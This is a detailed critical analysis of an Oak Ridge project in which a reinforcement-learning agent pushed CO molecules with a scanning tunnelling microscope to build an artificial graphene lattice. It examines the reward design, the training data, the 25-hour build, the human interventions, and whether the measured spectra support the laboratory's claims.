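A push that leaves the molecule 2 nm from its target scores 6. A push that doesn't move it scores 0, and one that leaves it 6 nm away, further than it started, scores −2. The program treats the molecule as having arrived once it is within a certain distance of the target, called the tolerance. The score rises from a little under 10 just outside the tolerance to 100 just inside it.

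Because of this jump, the agent earns much more for getting the molecule to its target than for moving it closer. The discount factor of 0.8 makes an arrival on the next push worth 80 now, and an arrival on the push after that worth 64. If the agent moves the molecule from 5 nm to 2 nm and then to its target, the total is 6 + 80, or 86. If the first push fails completely and the second succeeds, the total is 80. A single push that reaches the target earns 100, so the formula rewards finishing in as few pushes as possible. The smaller rewards are useful mainly at the start of training, when arrivals are rare and the agent would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from.

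The formula does not include the tip's condition, so a push that brings the molecule to its target scores 100 even if it damages the tip. The damage will spoil later pushes, but the agent's sum of rewards stops when the molecule arrives, so failures with the next molecule do not count against the push that caused them. Training therefore does little to teach the agent to protect the tip. The limits the team chose for voltage and current offer some protection.

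### Recording trial moves

An untrained agent chooses settings no better than chance, so the team began without one. The program pushed molecules with voltages, currents and speeds drawn at random from the permitted ranges, and recorded the state, the settings, the reward and whether the molecule had arrived. It stored the pushes in ordered series, called episodes, because the agent has to learn how one push affects the next.

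Random moves cover the full range of voltages and currents and include many failures, which are useful for learning what to avoid, but they include few examples of settings that work well. If the program drew evenly from the full range, only about one random push in 18 would have used settings from the region the team already favoured, 10 to 30 millivolts and 70 to 90 nanoamperes. The team therefore recorded additional moves inside this region.

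According to the tunnelling formula, the tip's height varies by only about 0.06 nm within the experts' region, compared with 0.2 nm over the full range, and the region lies at the end closer to the surface. By adding moves from this region, the team in effect steered the agent towards keeping the tip low and left it to find the best settings from there. If the trained agent tends to choose low voltages and high currents, this is at least partly because its training data came disproportionately from that region, so the tendency is not good evidence that the agent discovered those settings independently.

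Even with the extra moves, the data set was small, so the team enlarged it with copies of the records, adding random noise to the positions and angles and reshuffling the episodes. The noise was 1 to 5 percent of the scale, which in an image 10 nm wide is 0.1 to 0.5 nm, or up to about the width of two copper atoms. Settings that work for one position should also work for another close by. The noise on the voltage, current and speed was much smaller, at a thousandth of a unit on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.05 millivolts for the voltage. Narasimha and colleagues had already listed this kind of method, called data augmentation, among their techniques in a talk in March 2025.

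These copies make the agent less sensitive to small errors in position, but they add no information about how molecules respond to the tip. The team could also have made copies by rotating recorded moves by 120 degrees, since the crystal's symmetry would give the molecule an identical arrangement of copper atoms to cross. But the end of an STM tip is rarely symmetrical, so a real molecule might respond differently to a push in the new direction.

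### Training the actor and the critic

The team trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2015. DDPG suits tasks in which each action is a set of quantities, here voltage, current and speed, that can take any value in a range. Many simpler methods have to compare a fixed list of actions. Dividing each of these three quantities into only ten steps would produce a list of 1,000 combinations, most of which would appear rarely, if at all, in a small set of trial moves.

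DDPG trains two networks together. The actor is the agent, which turns a state s into settings μ(s). The critic takes a state s and settings a and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow, Q(s, a). The critic is needed only to train the actor, which can then choose pushes on the microscope without it.

The critic learns from the records. Suppose a push with settings a took the molecule from state s to a new state s′ and earned a reward r. The critic's estimate for that push should then match

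y = r + γ · Q(s′, μ(s′)),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.8. The second term is the critic's own estimate of what the actor will earn from the new state onwards. If the molecule has arrived, there is nothing further to earn and y is simply r. The critic's loss is the average of (y − Q(s, a))² over many recorded pushes, and training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce it.

The training program calculates how the critic's estimate would change if each setting the actor outputs were slightly higher or lower, then adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the estimate. It uses this method because there are no correct settings for the actor to copy. For example, if the critic's estimate is higher for a slightly larger current at a certain distance from the target, the actor will output a slightly larger current at that distance next time.

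Because y depends on the critic's own estimates, an error in one estimate can spread to others. DDPG reduces this risk by calculating y with slowly changing copies of the two networks. In the Oak Ridge version, each update moves the copies half a percent of the way towards the current networks.

The discount factor of 0.8 also makes learning easier, because rewards more than about five pushes ahead have little influence and the critic has less to predict. This short horizon suits a molecule that should reach its target in a few pushes. The DeepMind researchers used 0.99, which extends the range to about 100 steps. Their tasks were simulated, and the method solved most of them within 2.5 million steps. At one push a minute, an STM would need almost five years to collect that much data.

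When the team trained the networks on the stored moves, both losses fell. The actor's loss is the negative of the critic's estimate, so its fall means that the critic was rating the actor's settings more highly. It does not show that those settings would work on the microscope. Training shifts the actor towards settings that the critic rates highly, but the critic's ratings are least reliable for settings that are rare in the records, a well-known problem in learning from fixed data. On the microscope, a failed push would soon correct an overrated setting, but stored data cannot do this. The team used an early checkpoint, a copy of the networks saved early in training, which gave the actor less time to shift towards overrated settings.

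In their 2026 review, Narasimha and colleagues say that the offline stage allows "conservative learning from small data sets" and lets researchers narrow the search with expert knowledge. DDPG itself does little to make learning conservative because, unlike methods designed for fixed data, it has no penalty for choosing settings different from those in the records. At Oak Ridge, the caution came mostly from the early checkpoint, the limits on the settings and the extra moves in the experts' region.

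The agent then went on learning at the microscope. The program used records of the new pushes to adjust both networks further. It also varied the agent's choices slightly so that the agent would keep trying new settings. The adjustments were very small because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was one millionth for the actor and five millionths for the critic. These rates are 100 and 200 times smaller, respectively, than those in the DeepMind work.

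Small adjustments keep a few unlucky pushes from undoing the offline training, but they also limit how quickly the agent can respond to a change in the tip. The five numbers in its state don't describe the tip's shape, and the only result of the last push they include is the molecule's new position. With fixed weights, the agent would choose the same settings for the same positions whether the tip was sharp or blunt, apart from the small variations it adds. It can adapt to a new tip only by changing its weights, which requires learning from more pushes. A human operator can see from one blurred image that the tip has changed.

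### Freeing stuck molecules

When a molecule doesn't move from one iteration to the next, the program classes it as stuck and tries a series of hand-written remedies.

The system first aims past the target, moving the end of the tip's path a further tenth of the molecule's width beyond it on each attempt. If the detector's rectangle is 1 nm wide, each attempt adds 0.1 nm, and two or three attempts add up to one copper spacing. Overshooting probably works because a molecule lags behind the tip. The molecule jumps to the next copper atom only after the tip has moved some way ahead, so it may end up one atom short if the tip stops exactly at the target.

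When the overshoot reaches a set limit, the program changes direction. A straight line to the target can run at any angle to the rows of copper atoms, but a CO molecule moves most easily along a row, from one atom to its nearest neighbour. There are six such directions, 60 degrees apart. The program chooses the one closest to the direction of the target and pushes the molecule along it in short steps, each about a tenth of the distance. A route made up of moves along two rows is at most about 15 percent longer than a straight line. If the molecule still fails to reach its target after several attempts, the program makes small moves along randomly chosen rows to try to free it.

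These rules let the system try again when the agent's settings fail. They also make it harder to judge the agent from the finished lattice, because a molecule may have reached its target through an overshoot or a change of direction that the agent did not choose.

### Lining up the lattice with the copper

The targets must lie directly over copper atoms, because that is where CO molecules stand. The team therefore had to know the direction of the copper rows and the distance between atoms as the microscope measured it, and found both by moving CO molecules.

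To find the copper rows, the team pushed three CO molecules together into a line. When the line follows a row, neighbouring molecules are exactly two copper spacings apart, so this distance confirms the direction. The team then moved the middle molecule aside and repeated the procedure to find a second row. Finally, it rotated the scan frame, the area that the microscope images, so that its horizontal edge lay along a copper row. The angle has to be accurate because position errors grow towards the edge of the lattice. The corner molecules are 4.6 nm from the centre, where an angular error of about two degrees is enough to bring their targets closer to the wrong copper atoms.

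Errors in distance grow in the same way. An STM moves its tip with piezoelectric ceramics, which change length in response to voltage, and the conversion from voltage to distance is never perfect. To check the conversion, the team arranged one cell of the lattice by hand and measured it. The copper spacing, actually 0.254 nm, appeared as 0.226 nm on the microscope's scale. The team redesigned the target pattern using the 0.226 nm value and restarted the automated procedure.

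Without the 11 percent correction, a distance meant to be six copper spacings would have been 6.7, and each corner target would have been about two atoms too far from the centre. The molecules would have settled on the nearest copper atoms, some six spacings from their neighbours and others seven, forming a distorted lattice. A person had to arrange the test cell and correct the design, because even a perfectly trained agent would have built the wrong pattern from the uncorrected one.

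### Correcting for drift

Even a well-aligned pattern drifts out of alignment, because piezoelectric ceramics continue to creep after a change of voltage and slight changes in temperature shift the sample relative to the tip. A drift of 0.2 nm between an image and the next push would bring the tip down almost one copper spacing from the molecule's expected position.

The program corrects for drift with an anchor molecule that it treats as fixed, either a spare molecule or the one at the centre of the lattice. In each iteration it compares the anchor's position in the new image with its expected position, attributes the difference to drift and shifts the scan frame to cancel it. It also uses the measured drift to calculate how far to push the next molecule. The public code contains two other methods, one that averages the apparent motion of all the molecules that should be at rest and one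 that compares whole images. The team found the single anchor reliable, especially when the molecules were far apart.

Relying on a single anchor is risky because the detector can get its position wrong. When the tip changes, the images may suddenly look different or become noisy, and the low confidence threshold lets more false detections through. The program could then mistake a patch of noise for the anchor, calculate a large drift and move the tip across the surface to correct for movement that never happened.

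To prevent a runaway tip, the team set a limit of 1.5 times the average drift. If the average is 0.1 nm, for example, the program ignores any apparent drift of more than 0.15 nm and leaves the tip and frame where they are. But it would also ignore a real jump of that size, and would then work with a misplaced frame until later corrections or an operator fixed it.

### How much of the work is autonomous

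Accounts of this project use both "automated" and "autonomous". According to the review by Narasimha and colleagues, an automated experiment follows steps that researchers fixed in advance, while an autonomous one analyses its results as it goes and uses them to change what it does next. By this definition, the agent chooses the voltage, current and speed autonomously, because it learns from the outcome. Most of the remaining steps are automated. The drift correction and the remedies for stuck molecules respond to results, but only through fixed rules.

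The review calls the construction of the lattice autonomous. The team has also called its approach "semi-automated", because it still relies on human guidance and has no dependable way to repair the tip without an operator. "Semi-automated" fits the whole job better, because people chose the pattern and the reward, marked the molecules in the training images, decided which settings the agent could use and calibrated the microscope. The review stresses that experts design the workflow and supply its starting assumptions, even when a program then runs without help. The division of labour is common in this field, and *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* also describes a learned agent for short moves alongside programmed methods for assignment and path planning.

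Because of this division, the team can build a different pattern of CO molecules on the same copper just by supplying a new list of target positions, which are an input to the agent and not part of its training. A different molecule or surface would require new trial moves, new labelled images if the molecules looked different, and probably a new range of settings from someone who already knew how to move that molecule by hand.

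## The run records: learned settings against random ones, and the 25-hour build

Besides the 37-molecule lattice, the team gave the system two smaller patterns to build. One was the single cell with its molecules 7a (1.78 nm) apart, and the other was the laboratory's initials, ORNL, spelled out in CO molecules. The team also ran a trial in which the system used random settings and then switched to the agent's. These short runs are the main evidence that the agent learned something useful. The 25-hour build better shows how long the system could keep working and how much help it needed.

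### The single cell and the letters

While the system built the single cell, the reward rose until about iteration 120, and the episodes became shorter. The rise took about two hours, at roughly a minute per iteration. The agent had already trained on recorded moves, so a rise this long suggests that its settings were mediocre at first and improved with practice on the microscope.

The higher rewards and the shorter episodes are largely the same result, because the average reward per push has to rise when molecules need fewer pushes. For a molecule that starts 5 nm from its target, a push that brings it there scores 100 and any other push scores less than 10. If no push moves the molecule backwards, a successful episode averages between 10 and 19 points per push when it takes ten pushes, and between 50 and 55 when it takes two.

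The reward could also have risen without any learning. A molecule 1 nm from its target is easier to place than one 5 nm away, so the scores would improve during a build if the program moved the distant molecules first. The team could have separated the two effects by repeating the build with the agent's weights fixed.

The very low learning rate is another reason not to assume that the agent changed much in those two hours. The team adjusted the weights with Adam, a standard method that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. The agent's learning rate was one millionth, so if the program made one update per push, no weight had changed by much more than 0.0001 by iteration 120. A typical starting weight in a network of this size is a few hundred times larger. Many small changes in the same direction can still add up, but probably to no more than several millivolts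 in the chosen voltage. That might matter in an expert range only 20 millivolts wide, but it would only adjust what the agent had learned offline. If the program made many updates per push, the agent could have changed much more.

In its announcement, which AZoNano published a day later as *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), the laboratory presented the letters as a sign of the system's versatility. The letters show that the system can follow an irregular list of targets, but they are a weak test of precision, because an R is still readable when one molecule is a copper atom out of place. A lattice is a stricter test, since its electronic behaviour depends on the spacing.

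The program counted a molecule as placed once it was within 0.3 nm of its target. But neighbouring copper atoms are only 0.254 nm (a) apart, so the six atoms around the correct one also lie within the tolerance. The program would award the full 100 points for a molecule on any of these seven sites and go on to the next molecule. In a lattice with a spacing of 6a, a molecule one site off along a row would be 5a from one neighbour and 7a from the opposite one.

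If the same tolerance applied to the 37-molecule lattice and each molecule had a 90 percent chance of stopping on exactly the right atom, the chance of a flawless lattice would be about 2 percent. To give the lattice a 50 percent chance of being flawless, each molecule would need about a 98 percent chance of stopping on the right atom.

A tolerance of 0.13 nm, about half the distance between copper atoms, would accept only the correct site. But the program would then have to measure every position that accurately, despite drift and detection errors, or it would keep pushing molecules that were already in place, at some risk to the tip. The looser limit was probably a compromise. An operator can still spot a misplaced molecule in an image of the finished pattern, because a CO molecule can't rest between sites and any error is therefore at least one full copper spacing.

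### Random settings, then learned ones

In the most direct test of the agent, the program picked the voltage, current and speed at random for the first 100 iterations. The agent then chose the settings for the rest of the run, which ended with a finished structure. Rewards were higher and episodes shorter under the agent, so training on a small set of recorded moves had made its choices better than random ones.

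The 100 random iterations made up ten episodes, an average of ten pushes each. If every push had the same chance of success, ten episodes would be enough to estimate the average length only to within about three pushes either way. The round numbers could also mean that the program cut off each episode after ten pushes, in which case the random settings may have delivered few or no molecules.

Random settings are also easy to beat, and the agent could have done so just by keeping the tip low. The ratio of current to voltage controls how low the tip goes. Half of all random draws from the permitted ranges give a ratio below 0.9 nanoamperes per millivolt, while the middle of the experts' range gives 4. By the tunnelling formula, a typical random push therefore holds the tip about 0.06 nm higher than an expert would. Only about 13% of random pushes bring the tip as low as the gentlest setting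 in the experts' range, 30 millivolts and 70 nanoamperes. If a CO molecule moves reliably only when the tip is that low, a random program needs seven or eight pushes on average to find a suitable setting, close to the ten in the record.

The agent settled on low voltages and high currents, the region from which the team had taken extra training moves. A program fixed at 20 millivolts and 80 nanoamperes could do the same without learning. The team didn't test such a program, so the agent's advantage over a good fixed setting remains unmeasured. It could be large, since the agent can vary its settings with the direction and length of a move, or it could be close to zero. Tip speed would be a better test of independent learning than voltage or current, because the experts' region sets no limits on speed.

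Another weakness is that the random phase came first and the agent's phase second, in a single session. The tip may have changed in between, and the molecules left for the agent may have been easier or harder to move. Alternating between the two methods every 20 pushes or so would have spread such differences over both.

A fixed setting would need some tuning for the comparison to be fair, because good settings differ from tip to tip. An operator could make a few dozen trial moves with the tip in use, choose one voltage, current and speed, and keep them for the rest of the run. The public code for *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* already lets a user evaluate both a hand-coded routine and a trained agent on the microscope.

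The Oak Ridge trial also didn't compare the system with a skilled operator moving the same number of molecules by hand, which would show whether it saves time or only labour. Nor did it include a run without the programmed remedies for stuck molecules. If the overshoots and the moves along copper rows correct most of the failures, the choice of voltage and current matters less than it appears from the finished patterns.

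Such tests take microscope time, but not always much. If a fixed setting delivered a molecule on 30 percent of pushes and the agent on 60 percent, about 80 pushes, split equally between the two, would usually be enough to detect the difference. At the average pace of the large build, they would take a little over two hours. If the agent managed only 40 percent, the team would need about 700 pushes, or 19 hours, nearly as long as the whole lattice took. The team could therefore have demonstrated a large advantage quickly, but might not have thought a small one worth a day on the instrument.

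The team could make a first estimate from its existing records. These include trial moves inside the experts' region, each with its reward, and the average reward could stand in for that of the fixed setting. The random phase should also contain about 13 pushes with the tip at least as low as the experts would put it. That would be a very small sample, but it would come from the same session as the agent's moves and probably the same tip.

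The trial showed that the agent's settings were better than random ones. The laboratory claimed more in its announcement, as AZoNano published it, writing that the model learned "the best combination" of current, voltage and speed to move molecules "without damaging the microscope tip". Showing that the settings were the best would require comparing them with at least those that experts already use. The claim about damage is harder to defend, because the reward formula has no term for damage and people still had to repair the tip.

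### Nine hundred iterations for 37 molecules

The team began the large lattice with a new tip and retrained the agent for it. After correcting the distance scale with a hand-placed cell, the team began the automated process "all over again", in the preprint's words, which suggests an earlier attempt with the wrong scale.

The preprint shows images of the build at successive stages, the rewards, and the settings the agent chose in each iteration. Its text doesn't give the total number of iterations or the total time. In its announcement, the laboratory reported about 900 iterations over 25 hours, with each manipulation taking roughly a minute. The other numbers below are calculated from these.

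| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Molecules in the lattice | 37 |
| Iterations | about 900 |
| Total time | about 25 hours |
| Iterations per molecule | 24 |
| Time per molecule | 41 minutes |
| Average time per iteration | 1.7 minutes |
| 900 manipulations at one minute each | 15 hours |
| Time left over | 10 hours |

A 5 nm push takes only ten seconds even at the lowest permitted tip speed, so most of the quoted minute must be spent on imaging. The ten hours left over are harder to explain, but they may include tip repairs, restarts and extra images. The "roughly one minute" may also have been rounded down. At a minute and a half per manipulation, only two and a half hours would be left over.

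It is also unclear what the 25 hours include. If they cover only building the lattice, the team also spent time recording trial moves with the new tip, retraining the agent, finding the copper rows and placing the test cell. At the speeds above, a hundred trial moves would take one and a half to three hours. A laboratory repeating the work would have to plan for all of this, and retrain the agent again if it could not adapt to another large change in the tip.

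The most surprising figure in the record is the large build's average of 24 iterations per molecule with a trained agent. In the short trial, random settings used ten pushes per episode. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an episode may have ended before the molecule arrived and the large lattice posed harder problems. Even so, the agent's advantage in the short trial did not lead to a low average in the large build.

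A high total is normal in this kind of work. According to *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning*, even relatively small nanostructures take hundreds or thousands of manipulations. But the scoring rule strongly rewards the Oak Ridge agent for delivering a molecule in one or two pushes. The average was much higher, for several likely reasons.

The programmed remedies for stuck molecules take many iterations. Each step along a copper row covers only about a tenth of the distance, so if the program takes a new image after every step, one trip along a row takes about ten iterations. A few ordinary pushes, a few overshoots and one or two such trips would add up to 24.

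A damaged tip wastes iterations too, because the program can go on pushing, imaging and scoring with a tip that no longer moves molecules properly. At one minute per iteration, an hour of this would waste 60 iterations, as many as were used on average for two and a half molecules. More could be wasted if nobody was watching, for instance at night.

The average also doesn't show how evenly the iterations were spread across the molecules. If 27 of the molecules had taken five iterations each, the other ten would have taken about 76 each. Most of the day would then have gone into a few difficult cases, so a better choice of voltage and current would save little time. Better rules for blocked paths, or earlier detection of a bad tip, would help more. If instead nearly every molecule took about 24 iterations, the ordinary pushes were failing and the agent itself would need improvement.

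The agent also learns almost nothing from a late success about how it should have begun. With a discount factor of 0.8, an arrival on the 24th push adds only about 0.6 points to the value of the first push, compared with 80 points for an arrival on the second. This does little harm if the late successes came from the programmed remedies, but it means the agent learned less from the long, difficult cases than their share of the 900 iterations might suggest.

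### What people did during the build

People conditioned the tip, adjusted the path-planning settings and restarted the program. The team stresses the tip conditioning, which is needed because the tip has to come very close to a CO molecule on copper to move it, and this puts the tip at greater risk. *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for molecules that respond to the tip's electric field from further away, and there the tip hardly ever changes shape.

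The changes to the path-planning settings, which govern the remedies for stuck molecules, matter more for interpreting the result. The operators made these changes during the build, so they were developing the program as well as testing it, and part of the success belongs to the people who saw where it was failing. That is a reasonable way to complete a first lattice, but it leaves open whether the final version could build a second one from start to finish without further changes.

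Restarts probably set the build back the least, because the molecules already placed stay on the copper. After a restart, the program can find the molecules in a new image and assign the targets again. A molecule already on its target normally keeps it, because moving it elsewhere and bringing in a replacement can never shorten the total distance, since two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. An operator can therefore stop the program, repair the tip and continue with the same half-finished lattice.

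The run avoided some of the usual interruptions to a long experiment. The microscope, an Omicron Infinity, has a closed-cycle refrigerator, so nobody had to stop to refill it with liquid helium. Because of the drift correction, the operator also didn't have to realign the frame by hand before each push. Most of the routine work was automatic, and people mainly handled exceptions.

### "Without a human operator"

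The laboratory began its announcement by saying that the AI could build materials autonomously, "working more than 25 hours straight without a human operator", and in the next paragraph described "a fully automated system". Further down, it called the process "semi-automated" because an operator must "occasionally" step in to condition or repair the tip. The last description is accurate. The first is wrong if it refers to the 37-molecule lattice, and the laboratory mentioned no other run of that length.

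The researchers were more careful, and had already called their approach semi-automated in the preprint. In the announcement, Narasimha claimed "significantly reduced human input", a phrase also used in the preprint's abstract. In their 2026 review, Narasimha and colleagues list "continuous human oversight" among the safeguards in self-driving microscopy.

"Significantly reduced" is plausible. In a manual build, someone has to position the tip, choose the settings and check the image for every move. Here a program did this about 900 times, and a person was needed only when something went wrong. But the team has not quantified the reduction, which would require reporting how many minutes an operator spent at the controls and comparing that with the time a skilled person needs to build the same lattice by hand.

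The number of interventions would be just as useful to know, because "occasionally" could cover a wide range. If there were ten, evenly spaced over the 25 hours, an operator would have to step in about every two and a half hours, and could do other work in the laboratory but not leave the microscope overnight. With two, the system could run unattended for about eight hours at a time.

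## The electronic measurement: what the spectra show

The agent's reward depended only on where the molecules ended up, so the build could not show whether the copper's electrons had changed. To find out, the team recorded dI/dV spectra at points near the centre of the finished lattice and along a line across it. It also made two maps by scanning the tip over the area at a fixed height and voltage while the lock-in amplifier recorded dI/dV. People interpreted the results. In their 2026 review, Narasimha and colleagues call interpretation "still a heavily expert-driven task".

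Spectra from the centre of the lattice have a minimum at about 80 millivolts (mV), which the team attributes to the Dirac point. The minimum appears consistently across the lattice's width. The spectra also have shoulders, which the team attributes to the M points, where the bands level off. The team made one map at 80 mV and a second at 250 mV, which it chose as the shoulder energy. The signal over the lattice is weaker in the 80 mV map and stronger in the 250 mV map.

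The 10 mV ripple on the voltage blurs any sharp feature over about 17 mV if 10 mV is the ripple's peak value, or 24 mV if it is the root-mean-square value. The heat of the sample adds about 3 mV. The minimum and the shoulder are 170 mV apart, so the instrument could easily resolve them.

### Dividing by bare copper

The team divided each lattice spectrum by one of bare copper. If the same tip recorded both, this should remove the tip's features and the upward slope of the signal. Bare copper is a good reference because its surface state has no dip, so any structure in the ratio above −0.445 eV should come from the lattice.

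The slope is a minor problem. At a typical tip height, it is roughly 1 percent per 10 mV. If the signal doubles within 100 mV of the minimum, this slope moves the minimum down by about 4 mV. If the dip is so shallow that the signal at the shoulder is only a fifth higher than at the minimum, the shift is closer to 60 mV. Division should remove most of even this larger shift.

A bump in the reference would do more harm. Suppose the bare-copper spectrum had a small peak at 80 mV, caused by the tip or by electron waves reflected from a stray molecule. Every ratio would then have a dip at 80 mV, even if the lattice had none. The false dip would stay at the same voltage across the lattice, because the team divided every spectrum by the same reference. The dip's consistent voltage along the line is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. It does count against the dip coming from simple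 standing waves near the lattice's edge. Such waves would repeat about every 1.4 nm at this energy, and their minima would shift in voltage from place to place.

The maps are a better safeguard against a bad reference because the tip and voltage within each map are the same for the lattice and the surrounding copper, so comparing them needs no division. CO molecules usually look dark, which could explain a dark patch at 80 mV but not a bright one at 250 mV. The reversal is good evidence that the molecules changed how many electron states were available at these energies.

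The depth of the dip is harder to interpret than its voltage. Electrons from the bulk of the copper also reach the tip, so the ratio would not fall to zero even over a perfect, infinite lattice. Also, if the operator sets the tip's height by the current at each spot, the feedback moves the tip closer where there are fewer states, which partly hides the shortage.

### Comparing the energies with theory

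Khajetoorians and colleagues describe a V-shaped density of states as the sign of molecular graphene, but other effects can also produce a dip. The energy of the dip is a stricter test. For a spacing of 6a, the simple estimate puts the Dirac point at 0.31 eV, which is 0.23 eV above the observed minimum at 0.08 eV. For the estimate to match the observed minimum, the electrons would need an effective mass of 0.55, well above the usual range of 0.38 to 0.44.

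The hand-built lattice of 2012 provides a second prediction, which does not depend on the effective mass. Its molecules were 1.92 nm apart, and its Dirac point lay close to the Fermi level, or about 0.445 eV above the bottom of the copper band. Energies measured from the bottom of the band are roughly proportional to 1/d². At the Oak Ridge spacing, the Dirac point should therefore be

0.445 × (1.92 / 1.524)² = 0.71 eV

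above the bottom of the band, or 0.26 eV above the Fermi level. If the Dirac point of the 2012 lattice was up to 0.03 eV from the Fermi level, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.31 eV.

By the same scaling, the hopping strength t should be about 0.14 eV at 6a, compared with 0.090 eV in the 2012 lattice. In the simplest hopping model, the upper M shoulder lies an energy t above the Dirac point. The Oak Ridge shoulder is 0.17 eV above the minimum.

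| | Dirac energy (eV) | Upper shoulder above Dirac point (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge measurement | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Scaled from 2012, spacing 6a | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Scaled from 2012, spacing 6.7a | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Scaled from 2012, spacing 7a | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The energy of the minimum fits a spacing of 7a, but the distance from the minimum to the shoulder fits 6a better. For a spacing of 6a, the whole pattern is roughly 0.2 eV too low.

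### Possible reasons for the difference

A wider spacing than the team intended would lower the Dirac energy. With the uncorrected distance scale, neighbouring molecules would have been about 6.7a apart on average, and the predicted Dirac energy would be 0.11 eV, close to the measured value. But the team corrected the scale before it built the lattice, and a wider spacing would also bring the shoulder closer to the minimum. An image of the lattice beside two joined CO molecules could show whether the spacing was wider. Joined molecules are 2a apart, so neighbours in the lattice should be three times as far apart as the joined pair if the spacing is 6a, and three and a half times if it is 7a.

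A purely repulsive potential cannot lower the Dirac energy, so changing the strength of the molecules' repulsion does not help. The simplified model of Ghaemi and colleagues does allow a reduction, but bringing the Dirac point down to 0.08 eV would require a W of 0.23 eV, which would put the upper shoulder at 0.35 eV instead of 0.25 eV.

The small size of the patch is a more promising explanation. The 54 gaps are arranged like the carbon atoms in circumcoronene, a flat hydrocarbon molecule of 19 hexagonal rings. In a structure this small, the most visible dip might lie between two separate energy levels below the Dirac energy. The open edges blur the levels, so only a calculation could show whether this happens.

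Experiments confirm that size and edges matter. In *Artificial Graphene Nanoribbons*, Trainer, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) arranged CO molecules on copper into narrow strips and found that strips with suitable edges became effectively gapped. Baddorf and colleagues linked the width of their CO wires to whether they behaved as conductors or semiconductors. These results are for strips and do not give the size of any shift in a hexagon.

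A fourth possibility is that the features are mislabeled. In the wave model, the lower M point lies 0.19 eV below the Dirac point, however strong the repulsion is. If the shoulder at 250 mV were the lower M point, the Dirac point would be at about 0.44 eV, slightly above the 0.31 to 0.42 eV that the model predicts for a 6a lattice. The minimum at 80 mV would then come from something else, such as the energy levels of the small patch. There should also be a second dip near 440 mV, but the team reports only the one at 80 mV.

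The difference is unresolved. The estimates describe an infinite lattice of idealised molecules, while the measurement comes from 37 real ones, so the difference does not mean that the team made an error. In the preprint, the team supports its assignment by comparing the features with earlier reports, without a band calculation or a fit to the spectrum.

*Fingerprints of Dirac points in first-principles scanning tunneling spectra of graphene* (2011) reports such a calculation for real graphene on copper. It computes both the bands and the spectrum an STM should record, and uses them to trace a measured minimum at −0.35 eV to the Dirac point. In the calculation, the dip can appear a few tens of millielectronvolts closer to the Fermi level than the Dirac point itself. The Oak Ridge minimum is shifted in the same direction, but by several times as much. The dip became hard to identify when the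 calculation included too few wavevectors, which is a reason for caution with a small patch, because it has few electron states.

Researchers could use either of two existing methods to model the Oak Ridge lattice. *Molecular graphene under the eye of scattering theory* (Hammar, Berggren and Fransson, 2013) treats each molecule as a separate obstacle that scatters the surface electrons, whereas earlier models had assumed infinite lattices. Researchers could enter the 37 actual positions and calculate the spectrum at the centre, including the effect of the open edges. *Multiscale study of artificial quantum lattices formed on Cu(111) surfaces*, by Coger, Ganesh and Kuroda, starts from the atoms. It simulates extended honeycomb and kagome-like CO lattices, varying the spacing of the molecules and their positions relative to the copper atoms. It reports agreement with recent experiments, but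 its abstract gives no Dirac energies. Ganesh is also one of the preprint's seven authors, so the collaboration already has the expertise for this comparison.

### Measurements that would strengthen the case

The most practical test is to build the same patch with a different spacing. *Density-functional investigation of molecular graphene* found that the density of the molecules changes the energy of the Dirac crossing relative to the Fermi level. Going from 6a to 7a should lower it by about 0.19 eV. If the unexplained offset stays roughly the same, the minimum should move from 80 mV to about −110 mV. A false dip caused by the tip or the reference would not follow the spacing in this way. (A caption in the review by Khajetoorians and colleagues gives the opposite direction for this shift, but a larger cell holds more electrons, which puts the Fermi level higher in the bands.)

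Yang and colleagues may already have some of the data, since they reported graphene-like lattices with tunable spacing and control over the Fermi level in their 2026 talk. Spectra from two or three of those lattices, plotted together, would be much more convincing than a spectrum from one.

A control patch would test whether the honeycomb matters. Any group of repulsive molecules pushes electrons to higher energies, which might by itself make a patch darker at 80 mV and brighter at 250 mV. With a different list of targets and no new training, the system could place 37 molecules irregularly on top of copper atoms, over a hexagon of the same size. The average repulsion would stay the same. The two maps would no longer be evidence for artificial graphene if the irregular patch produced them too. If the contrast disappeared, the regular arrangement must have caused it.

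Spectra from the original lattice could test whether the shoulders are labelled correctly. The hopping model predicts upper and lower shoulders of equal strength at the centre of a gap. Midway between two neighbouring gaps, the lower shoulder should be about twice as strong as the upper, because more of its electron waves add up there and more of the upper shoulder's waves cancel. Neither a tip artefact nor a smooth background would produce this pattern.

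The strongest test is to measure how energy changes with wavevector. *Momentum-Space Imaging of the Dirac Band Structure in Molecular Graphene*, a conference abstract from 2014, describes how researchers did this with an STM on the same kind of CO lattice. Electron waves that scatter from irregularities interfere and leave ripples in the dI/dV maps. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image into its component waves, gives the wavevectors of the ripples. Repeating this at many voltages traces the bands. Near a Dirac point, energy should change in proportion to wavevector. The researchers also used the patterns to study the electrons' chirality, which a dip in the density of states can't reveal. Chirality links an electron's direction of travel to the way its wave divides between the two sets of honeycomb sites.

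The Oak Ridge patch is too small for this method to work well. An image 8 nm wide can separate wavevectors only if they differ by at least about 0.8 per nanometre. At 0.1 eV from the Dirac point, a cone should be about 0.7 per nanometre across, so the ripples would be hard to distinguish from the shape of the patch. A hexagon twice as wide would halve the limit but would take 127 molecules.

Photoemission normally averages over an area much larger than anything an STM can build. *Experimental observation of Dirac cones in artificial graphene lattices* could still use it because C₆₀ molecules arrange themselves into a regular layer, with neighbours 4a apart, and can cover large areas of the copper without a tip to place them.

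### "Exactly like real graphene"

The spectra do not justify the laboratory's statement, in its announcement as AZoNano published it, that finding a Dirac point proved the material "behaved exactly like real graphene". They contain a dip and shoulders in a plausible arrangement, but the dip's energy disagrees with the estimate, and they do not show the proportional relation between energy and wavevector that makes graphene's electrons behave as if they had no mass.

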